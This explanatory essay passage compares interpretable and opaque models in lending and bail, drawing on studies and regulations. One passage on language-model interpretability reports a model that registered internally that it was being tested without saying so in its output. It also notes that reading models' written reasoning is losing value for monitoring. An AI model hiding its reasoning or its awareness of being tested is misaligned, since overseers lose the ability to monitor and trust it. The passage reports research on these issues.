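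An overseer who wants a readable model also has to choose which kind to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine readable methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, and seven on 79 datasets where it was to sort cases into two classes. For quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, usually performed best. For two-class problems, the ranking was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would perform best. Approving or refusing a loan is a two-class problem, so a lender has to try several methods on its own data. The comparison included only readable methods, so it does not measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer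 to train.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a sensible way to find the accuracy gap between simple and complex models in a particular case. The analyst starts with a linear model or a decision tree, then tries an additive model, then more complex ones, and measures how much accuracy each step adds.

### Curves too irregular to audit

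Additive models are accurate partly because their curves can take almost any shape. Koike objected in *BAM* (November 2026) that many of these curves are too irregular to check against expert knowledge. When Koike fitted an explainable boosting machine to records of Titanic passengers, the curves for age and fare were so uneven that it was hard to see a trend in them. Terms for pairs of inputs give the reader more to check. The default settings allow five of these terms for every input, so a model with 13 inputs can have 65 contour maps in addition to its 13 curves.

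Koike's alternative uses a few maps, each with a single smooth peak or valley. For one Titanic passenger, a version with three maps added contributions of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a starting value of −0.010. The total of about −1.92 corresponds to a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the score comes from the second map, which lowers the chances of adults in the cheaper classes. A historian could check that effect against what is known about the disaster.

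The smoother shapes reduce accuracy on some datasets but not on others. The table shows the root mean squared error (lower is better) for two of Koike's six datasets.

| Model | Bicycle rentals | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 | 0.728 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves only | 99.8 | 0.550 |
| Koike's model, 15 smooth maps | 66.0 | 0.589 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves and pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 |
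| Better of two opaque models | 40.6 | 0.469 |

Bicycle rentals show why a model may need to consider pairs of inputs together. Demand at eight in the morning may be high on a working day and low on a Sunday, and a model that adds one curve for the hour to another for the day cannot represent this. Koike's model predicts rentals much better than the curves alone, but predicts house prices slightly worse. On house prices, the boosting machine with pairs matches the best opaque model, but an overseer has dozens of maps to read.

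Koike judged readability by looking at the plots, not by testing readers. Even so, the objection is valid, because a model that people can inspect in principle may still be more than an auditor can get through. An irregular curve does at least show a real feature of the model, so the auditor can ask the lender about a strange jump at age 43. The auditor could also insist on fewer terms, or on curves that only rise or only fall.

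### The price of a one-sentence rule

Marketers can measure the cost of readability in money. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) uses an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households from a pool of 176,961. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate how much profit any rule for choosing recipients would have made. The study's strictest standard of readability requires a rule that a shop assistant could state in one sentence with three clauses.

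The best such rule made 7.5% less profit than the best opaque model, or 23 cents less per customer, but 38 cents more per customer than sending the discount to everyone. This one-sentence rule therefore captured about 62% of the extra profit the opaque model could make by choosing who got the discount. The rule selects people who spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Customers could understand it, although most would not know whether their own spending was in the top half.

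Zhang also tested building the opaque model first and then finding the sentence that best imitates it. This made less profit than learning a sentence directly from the data, as the theory predicts. Both methods produce a sentence of the same form, but only the direct one optimizes it for profit. This supports Rudin's advice to build a readable model from the start.

The estimate comes from one retailer's promotion in December 2003, so the percentage may be quite different elsewhere. But even a small loss per customer can outweigh a fine. For a firm with 10 million customers, Zhang estimates the loss at $2.3 million a month, while a $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement costs $2 million on average. A firm that cared only about profit might keep the opaque model and risk the fine.

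Customers don't necessarily lose when the firm does. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that opaque targeting can benefit consumers when firms compete to offer them better deals, but a monopolist may use the same model to charge them more. Zhang adds that a simple rule sometimes discriminates more than a complex model, because it makes cruder distinctions between people.

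### Images, text and open-ended tasks

Rudin's claim about accuracy is weaker for data without meaningful columns, such as photographs. A short rule about the brightness of a few pixels would be useless and hard to interpret. Explanations of image models have problems too. Some highlight the part of a picture that a network relies on, but Rudin shows a case where the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

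Rudin answers this by defining readability differently for images. Researchers have built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from the training photographs. These networks add up the similarities to reach a decision, and so far they have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A reader can see which examples counted and by how much, but still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

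Readable models can handle text if someone first turns it into meaningful columns. The junk-email dataset records the frequencies of particular words and characters, and logistic regression scores 0.921 on it. This works because the task is a single yes-or-no question. An AI agent that repairs software must interpret instructions, read thousands of lines of code and write new code, and no rule list or additive model can do that. Rudin's proposed rule would permit an opaque model for this job because no readable model is equally good.

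Researchers trying to make large models readable hoped, at their most ambitious, to read a neural network as a programmer reads a program. The network's behaviour depends on a vast number of weights, which set how strongly its parts affect one another. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a model with only one layer and describe why these weights are difficult to read. A single neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Researchers can separate the features mathematically, but the network packs so many of them into a limited space that large weights can connect features that never occur together. A reader who interpreted those weights literally would see functions that the network does not perform.

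Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have since adopted more limited goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that overseers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

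A promising tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from that description. The pair scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods.

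These descriptions are still post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's objection applies to them. The training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction but does not explicitly reward it for being faithful or easy to understand. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

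## Credit decisions: constrained models and reasons for refusal

Lenders in the United States and the European Union cannot choose a scoring model on accuracy alone, because the law entitles many refused applicants to an explanation. A scorecard makes the explanation easy to produce. A lender that prefers boosted trees can instead use them with monotonicity constraints, which fix whether a change in a given fact can raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk. These constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly, but the loss depends on the data and affects some borrowers more than others.

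### Reasons for refusal in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell applicants why they turned them down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

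The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without saying how it counted against the applicant.

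The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons for refusal. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Years in present job | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 |
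| Use of existing credit cards | 28 | 25 | None |

The lender would give payment history as the first reason and years in the present job as the second.

A boosted-tree model has no separate points for each fact about an applicant, because a single tree may combine several facts. Credit-scoring researchers often divide its predictions among the facts using Shapley values, a method from game theory that Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) describe in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the predicted risk starts at 10%. Missed payments alone would raise it to 16%, a low income alone to 12%, and both together to 24%. Missed payments add 6 percentage points if they come first and 12 if they come second, so their share is the average, 9. Low income adds 2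 or 8, so its share is 5.

The shares add up to the full 14-point rise, but how they are divided is a convention. A lender that always added income last would give it 8 points and missed payments 6, and would list the two reasons in the opposite order. The program must also fill in typical values for the facts it leaves out, and the values chosen can change the shares. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations therefore applies to reasons chosen this way.

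In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB stated that lenders using AI in credit decisions still have to meet the notice requirements (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). Another circular, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a sample checklist when none of them fits. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation still requires accurate and specific reasons, so a lender with an opaque model has the same duty as before but less official guidance on how to meet it.

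In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the provisions that supported disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that criticises the rule, lists its three major changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. American lenders must still explain refusals, but under Regulation B they now have less reason to look for the gaps between racial groups that Blattner and colleagues' simulated regulator tried to close.

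### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit bureau only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, scoring someone counts as an automated decision if a company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give that person a contract.

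In February 2025, the court clarified what the explanation must contain in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, IDPC. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests (MLex, 2025).

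The ruling makes it harder for lenders to use opaque models, though it doesn't require readable ones. A printout of a thousand decision trees would hardly be concise or intelligible, and a simpler model that approximates them may not describe the principles the lender actually applied. A lender that uses a scorecard can meet both requirements by showing applicants their points.

A 2023 directive on consumer credit gives borrowers further rights. According to the timetable in Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under the text on the legal website Lawplayer, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment's logic and risks.

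The EU's AI Act will add duties for the systems themselves. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In late 2026, European lenders therefore have to explain individual decisions but do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

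### Pressure from bank supervisors

American bank supervisors also treat complexity as a risk, though they have recently reduced the pressure on banks to avoid it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and it suggests measures of interpretability as one way to check a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It does not apply to simple arithmetic or to fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, because it does not count these as models.

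However, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It says that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. For now, the duty to give reasons probably does more than supervision to encourage readable models in the United States.

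### How a monotonicity constraint works

A boosted-tree program builds each of its small trees by trying many ways to divide borrowers in two, such as fewer than two missed payments versus two or more, and keeping the split that reduces the error most. It may therefore keep a split that happens to fit past loans but makes no economic sense.

Suppose a lender has the records below, which are invented. Risk generally rises with missed payments, but the 100 borrowers with three missed payments happened to default less often than those with two.

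| Missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Predicted risk without the constraint | Predicted risk with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 56 | 14% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 11% | 13.4% |
| 4 or more | 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% |

Without the constraint, an applicant with two missed payments could lower their predicted risk by missing another. To prevent this, the modeller first specifies that more missed payments may not lower the predicted risk. The program then grows the tree as usual. It can separate borrowers with no missed payments from everyone else, because the risk rises from 5% to about 11%. It rejects a split between two and three missed payments, even if the split would reduce the error, because the risk would fall from 14% to 11%. The two groups stay together at 13.4%, their combined default rate.

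Checking each split in this way is not enough, because splits on other facts can reverse the order further down the tree. Suppose a tree separates borrowers with fewer than two missed payments (6%) from those with more (14%), then divides each group by type of employment. Self-employed borrowers get 12% in the first group and 11% in the second, so a self-employed applicant would again do better by missing payments. The program therefore sets a limit between the two groups, such as the midpoint of 10%, as the maximum for any subgroup with fewer missed payments and the minimum for any with more. Self-employed borrowers with fewer missed payments now get 10% instead of 12%, which restores the order but makes their prediction less accurate.

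If every tree obeys the constraint, so does their sum. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, explains that XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, enforce it mainly by restricting splits and limiting values. A third program, CatBoost, adjusts the values after each round of training.

The constrained model is still opaque, since it may contain hundreds of trees and nobody could recompute a score by hand. But the lender can be certain that another missed payment will never help an applicant if nothing else changes. This makes a refusal notice more useful, because an applicant who reads "missed payments" can be sure that having fewer would not have hurt, which American law doesn't otherwise guarantee. However, this certainty applies to only one change at a time. Closing an old credit card may reduce a borrower's available credit and also shorten their credit history, and one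 effect could raise the score while the other lowers it.

### The loss of accuracy

Koklev measured the cost of these constraints on five public datasets, using all three programs. Each constrained model had an unconstrained twin with the same training data and the same range of settings to choose from. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Koklev defines the price of the constraints as

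price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

A fall from 0.800 to 0.792 is therefore a reduction of 1%. The table shows averages over the three programs. It also shows the change in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A lower Brier score is better.

| Dataset | Records | Inputs with a fixed direction | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
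|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowing) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit (consumer loans) | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The largest loss for any single program was 2.9%, on the Polish data. On the German data, CatBoost did 0.5% better with constraints than without. This could be chance, since there were only 300 test cases, but a constraint can improve a model by stopping it from learning accidental patterns in a small sample, like the dip at three missed payments.

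Koklev suggests that constraints reduce predictive performance more when there are many of them relative to the amount of data. The consumer-borrowing data fit this explanation. They had nearly the same share of constrained inputs as the Polish data but 14 times as many records, and the constraints barely reduced performance. But five datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, and the Polish data also differ in that they describe companies rather than people.

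AUC may understate the practical size of the Polish loss. A bank that only ranks applicants might accept a 2.4% fall in AUC, but one that also uses the predicted probabilities to set interest rates or decide how much capital to hold would care more about the 12.9% rise in the Brier score.

The modeller also has to choose the right direction for each constraint. When Koklev reversed the constraints, XGBoost's AUC fell by 8.6% on average, and by 21.2% on the consumer-borrowing data. Koklev recommends leaving an input unconstrained when its direction is unclear, as with age, where risk may be higher among both the youngest and the oldest borrowers. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones. Koklev takes this to mean that constraints in either direction substantially lower AUC on this dataset, but some of the 41 supposedly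 correct directions may have been wrong.

### Which borrowers' scores change

An average loss of accuracy can hide large changes for particular people. Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans with and without constraints and compared the predictions for each borrower. The constraints moved predicted risks towards the average. The predicted risk of people who later defaulted fell more than that of people who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model was less accurate.

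*Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by team members de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, adds that some borrowers whom the unconstrained model rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes, looked riskier under the constraints. If a lender approves everyone with an estimated risk below 10%, a borrower who moves from 9% to 11% loses the loan, while one who moves from 20% to 17% is still refused. If the lender sets interest rates by risk, the safest borrowers pay more and the riskiest pay less. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the constraints would not in principle harm people's access to credit. This may be true of the total number of loans but not of every group.

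De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe the loss of accuracy as "in the second decimal". If they mean a drop of about 0.01 from an AUC near 0.7, the loss is about 1.4%, many times what Koklev found on loans from the same platform. Koklev's version of the data had only eight inputs, three of them constrained, so the lower figure may not apply to a model with many more inputs.

### The cost in money

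A 2023 study of more than 50,000 credit exposures to European companies estimated what a lender would earn with each of several models. It simulated an investment of €100 in every company that a model rated safe enough, and assumed that the lender loses 45% of what a defaulter owes. The best opaque model earned 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points a year more than the best readable one, or €1.5 million to €2 million a year on a €1 billion loan book. That difference is 30% to 40% of the commercial margin of 0.5 percentage points that the simulated lender added to each loan.

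The readable models here were additive models, with one curve per input. Forcing some of the curves to only rise or only fall did not affect returns. A lender that used logistic regression instead would have earned about 25 to 30 basis points less than with the best opaque model, or €2.5 million to €3 million on the same book. Much of the cost of readability in this study therefore came from using an old method.

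One neural network earned more than the additive models, but the opaque models built from decision trees did not. The neural network earned the most even though it was among the worst at ranking borrowers by risk, possibly because each model set its own interest rates and the simulated borrowers accepted any rate it offered. A model that overestimated risk could charge more, up to a cap, without losing customers. Real borrowers might go to a cheaper lender, so the €1.5 million to €2 million figure is a rough guide at best.

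Other researchers report larger gains from complex models. *Machine learning in credit risk* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022) reviews earlier work and reports that machine learning classified defaults up to 20% better than traditional statistical models. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that it could reduce the capital a bank must hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%. If a €1 billion loan book requires €80 million of capital, and each euro of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year, the saving would be about €1 million to €1.4 million a year. A supervisor should welcome the saving only if the lower estimates of risk are accurate, because the capital is there to absorb losses when estimates are wrong.

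The 20% figure is the top of a range, and it compares machine learning with traditional methods, not with newer readable ones. Schwartz and colleagues tested the newer ones on Lending Club data. They first trained XGBoost on all the inputs, used Shapley values to find the ten that mattered most, and discarded the other 88.5%. They then used those ten to train two readable models, an explainable boosting machine and a logistic regression with extra yes-or-no inputs taken from very small trees. Both performed about as well as XGBoost with every input. The opaque XGBoost model helped choose the inputs but played no part in scoring applicants, so a lender could give reasons directly from the readable model.

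A complex model may be more accurate, but supervising it takes work. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó identify up to 13 factors that could make a machine-learning model harder to supervise. They propose scoring each model on these factors and comparing the result with its gain in accuracy, using weights that depend on how the bank uses the model and how much risk the supervisor tolerates. Under this method, the same model could be acceptable for one purpose but too difficult to supervise for another.

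### Who pays for a wrong refusal

A lender's profits don't reflect most of the harm it does by refusing people who would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns £300 on a £10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses £4,500 if they default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 300/(300 + 4,500), or 6.25%. The lender will therefore refuse applicants with a 7% risk, even though 93 of every 100 would have repaid. It loses £300 in profit on each of those 93, but the applicant may have to take a more expensive loan elsewhere or do without a car they need for work.

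The harm that mistaken refusals do to applicants strengthens the case for accuracy as well as for explanations. If a readable model refuses 100 more good borrowers than an opaque one, the lender loses £30,000 and 100 people go without loans. An explanation helps some refused applicants, such as those whose files wrongly record a missed payment, because they can find the error and challenge it. It does little for an applicant whose file is correct but whom the readable model misjudges.

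AUC does not show how many people fall into either group. A lender could get a better estimate by setting both models to approve the same number of past borrowers and counting how many borrowers who repaid would have been refused by each model. To learn whether the applicants its model rejects would repay, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of them and accept the extra defaults.

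## Bail and sentencing: short checklists against complex predictions

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court, just as a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in custody. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or can set bail, which is money the defendant must deposit to go free. Many defendants cannot pay and stay in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average stay in New York City is about two months, which cannot be returned to a defendant who would have attended every hearing.

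Many courts give judges a risk score to help with bail and sentencing decisions. Some scores are secret or complex, and others are simple enough to work out on paper. When tested on court records, short rules predict about as well as the best-known secret score, though a complex model may have a small advantage over both.

### A secret score and a three-rule list

COMPAS is a risk-assessment program that American courts use in bail, parole and sentencing decisions. Its owner, the company equivant, keeps the formula secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program then gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

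Rudin compares COMPAS with the three-rule list that the program CORELS learned from Florida records. In plain words, the list works like this:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

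The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that, on records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS wrongly predict arrests at similar rates and miss arrests at similar rates.

A judge who reads the checklist can see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves that out too, according to Rudin. Courts tell judges to consider the seriousness of the charge themselves, but many judges may not know that the score ignores it.

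Secrecy also makes accusations of bias hard to settle. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race because a linear model imitating it reproduced its scores better when race was included. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies, since COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not use race itself. If equivant published the formula, anyone could check whether it included race. Rudin adds that COMPAS is probably not complicated, since experts designed it and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if they could see it.

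Long forms also give staff more chances to make mistakes. If staff mistype each field independently with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with *n* fields is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Fields on the form | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 3 (age, sex and earlier offences, as in the rule list) | 3% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 130 | 73% |

Rudin uses this typing-error argument against COMPAS, counting more than 130 inputs. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs. If that is right, only about 6% of forms contain a mistake that could affect the risk score, and many of those mistakes would be too small to change a decision. The argument is sound for a score that uses 130 fields, but it may not apply to COMPAS.

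### Predicting from two facts

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested how little information a formula needs to match COMPAS. A simple linear formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending correctly about 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives an accuracy of 65.4% for COMPAS and 66.6% for a formula using seven facts, so the five extra facts made no real difference.

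Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to make the same predictions from short descriptions of real defendants. The participants averaged 62% accuracy, close to COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined. The comparison with untrained people is therefore a poor reason to abandon risk scores, and it is irrelevant to whether a score needs many inputs.

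The company objects that Dressel and Farid probably tested their two-fact formula on the same records they used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. This can be a serious problem for a model with hundreds of adjustable parts, but the exaggeration should be small here because a formula with two inputs can't be fitted closely to the quirks of a large set of records. The company also argues that the result vindicates COMPAS because it shows that the program meets the usual standard for such tools, an AUC of 0.70. That may be true, but it gives a court no reason to buy a secret score when two facts from the defendant's file predict about as well.

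### How to build a checklist

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) gives a method, called "select, regress and round", for making short scorecards that a court could follow without specialist software. The designer first sets the maximum number of facts, *k*, and the maximum points for any fact, *M*.

1. **Select.** Start with no facts and add one at a time, each time choosing the fact that most improves the fit to past cases, until there are *k*.
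2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to the chosen facts, with a penalty that shrinks weak weights and can reduce them to zero.
3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest is *M*, then round each to the nearest whole number.

If *β*ⱼ is the fitted weight of fact *j*, the last step is

points for fact *j* = round(*M* × *β*ⱼ / largest weight, ignoring signs)

The table shows how to build a checklist for predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date, with *M* set to 3. The fitted weights are invented, but the points match the checklist Jung and colleagues made for a real court.

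| Fact about the defendant | Fitted weight | Rescaled weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed two or more court dates before | 1.20 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Missed one court date before | 0.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 1.10 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 1 |

Defendants aged 51 or over get no points for age, and those who have never missed a court date get none for their record. Suppose the court releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record scores 4 and has to post bail.

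Jung and colleagues tested this rule on about 165,000 non-violent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office handled between 2010 and 2015. The judges had set bail for 31% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers estimated that the checklist would have reduced the share facing bail by about a third, to 21%, and that 13.0% of all defendants would have missed a court date. At every possible cut-off, the two-fact checklist did almost exactly as well as a random forest that used all 64 recorded facts.

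These are estimates because the checklist would have released some people for whom the judges set bail. Jung and colleagues used a model to predict whether those people would have missed court, based on similar defendants. The predictions would be too optimistic if judges had noticed warning signs that weren't in the records. To test this, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve their odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimated rate of missed court dates by only half a percentage point. A trait strong enough to triple the odds changed it by about one point.

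The checklists did less well outside the courtroom. *Simple rules for complex decisions*, the 2017 version of the paper, reported that they matched random forests in bail decisions and that this basic result held across 22 domains. But in the 2020 version, checklists of up to five facts had an average AUC of 87% on the 21 domains other than bail, all public datasets, against 92% for random forests. Given one random case of each outcome, a checklist would rank the two in the wrong order about 13 times in 100, and a forest about 8 times. The checklists did, however, match logistic regression that used every available fact. All the linear methods did badly on one dataset of chess endgames, probably because the value of a piece's position depends on where the other pieces are.

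The same tests cast doubt on Rudin's warning that rounding tends to produce inaccurate scorecards. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with SLIM, a program Rudin helped develop that searches directly for the best whole-number points, and allowed SLIM up to six hours per model. Both methods averaged 86% accuracy, and their results were nearly identical even on the seven datasets where SLIM found the best possible answer.

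Jung and colleagues also explain why so little accuracy disappears. They treat simplification as adding random noise to the scores of a full logistic regression. If those scores follow a bell curve within each outcome group, then

AUC of checklist = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + *γ*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *γ* is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. For five-fact checklists, *γ* averaged 0.22. At that level, a full model's AUC falls from 90% to about 88%, or from 70% to about 68%. The formula does not count patterns that a random forest finds but a logistic regression misses, and missing those patterns caused most of the checklists' five-point loss.

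### A complex model against New York's judges

Kleinberg and colleagues make the best-known case for a complex model in bail decisions. They trained boosted trees on defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, using age, the current charge and past record. Of the roughly 758,000 people in the data, judges released 73.6%. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so its headline crime figures refer to missed court dates.

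| | Judges | Model, jailing as many people | Model, with as many missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed, per 1,000 defendants | 264 | 264 | 154 |
| Missed court dates, per 1,000 defendants | 113 | 85 | 113 |

The model could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without increasing missed dates. Both figures assume judges always follow the model.

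To produce the table, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They gave each one the failure rate of similar defendants whom judges had released. This is risky for the same reason as in the checklist study, so they also made a comparison that doesn't require estimates for jailed defendants.

That comparison relies on some judges being stricter than others while seeing about the same mix of defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and court records show how all of those people behaved. The researchers could therefore have the model jail the riskiest members of this released group until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, and use the records to measure the results. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had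 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more.

Kleinberg and colleagues then recalculated their main results under the deliberately harsh assumption that the most lenient judges never jailed anyone who would have come to court. The model still achieved 58% of its original reduction in missed court dates and 44% of its original reduction in jailing. This is strong evidence that the judges made avoidable mistakes. Among the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, judges released nearly half, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

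### Gains from consistency and gains from complexity

Judges are inconsistent, and any fixed rule removes that inconsistency, so a model that outperforms judges may not outperform a checklist. In the data that Jung and colleagues used, some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on the judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues measured this effect by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Its training data didn't include who missed court, so it could learn only the judges' usual habits. Following those habits every time would still have worked better than the judges' actual decisions, matching the 9.9% reduction in missed court dates with a 4.7-percentage-point increase in the share of defendants jailed, instead of 6.6. The judges had information that the model lacked, such as a defendant's manner in court,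 but on average it seems to have made their decisions worse.

In the New York study's one comparison of simpler and more complex statistics, boosted trees produced a 25% larger gain than logistic regression. Applied to the headline figures, this means that regression would have reduced missed dates from 113 to about 91 per 1,000 defendants, and the trees to 85. Logistic regression would therefore have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The trees would have prevented about six more missed dates per 1,000, which a court could reasonably weigh against the benefit of a rule that defendants can read and challenge.

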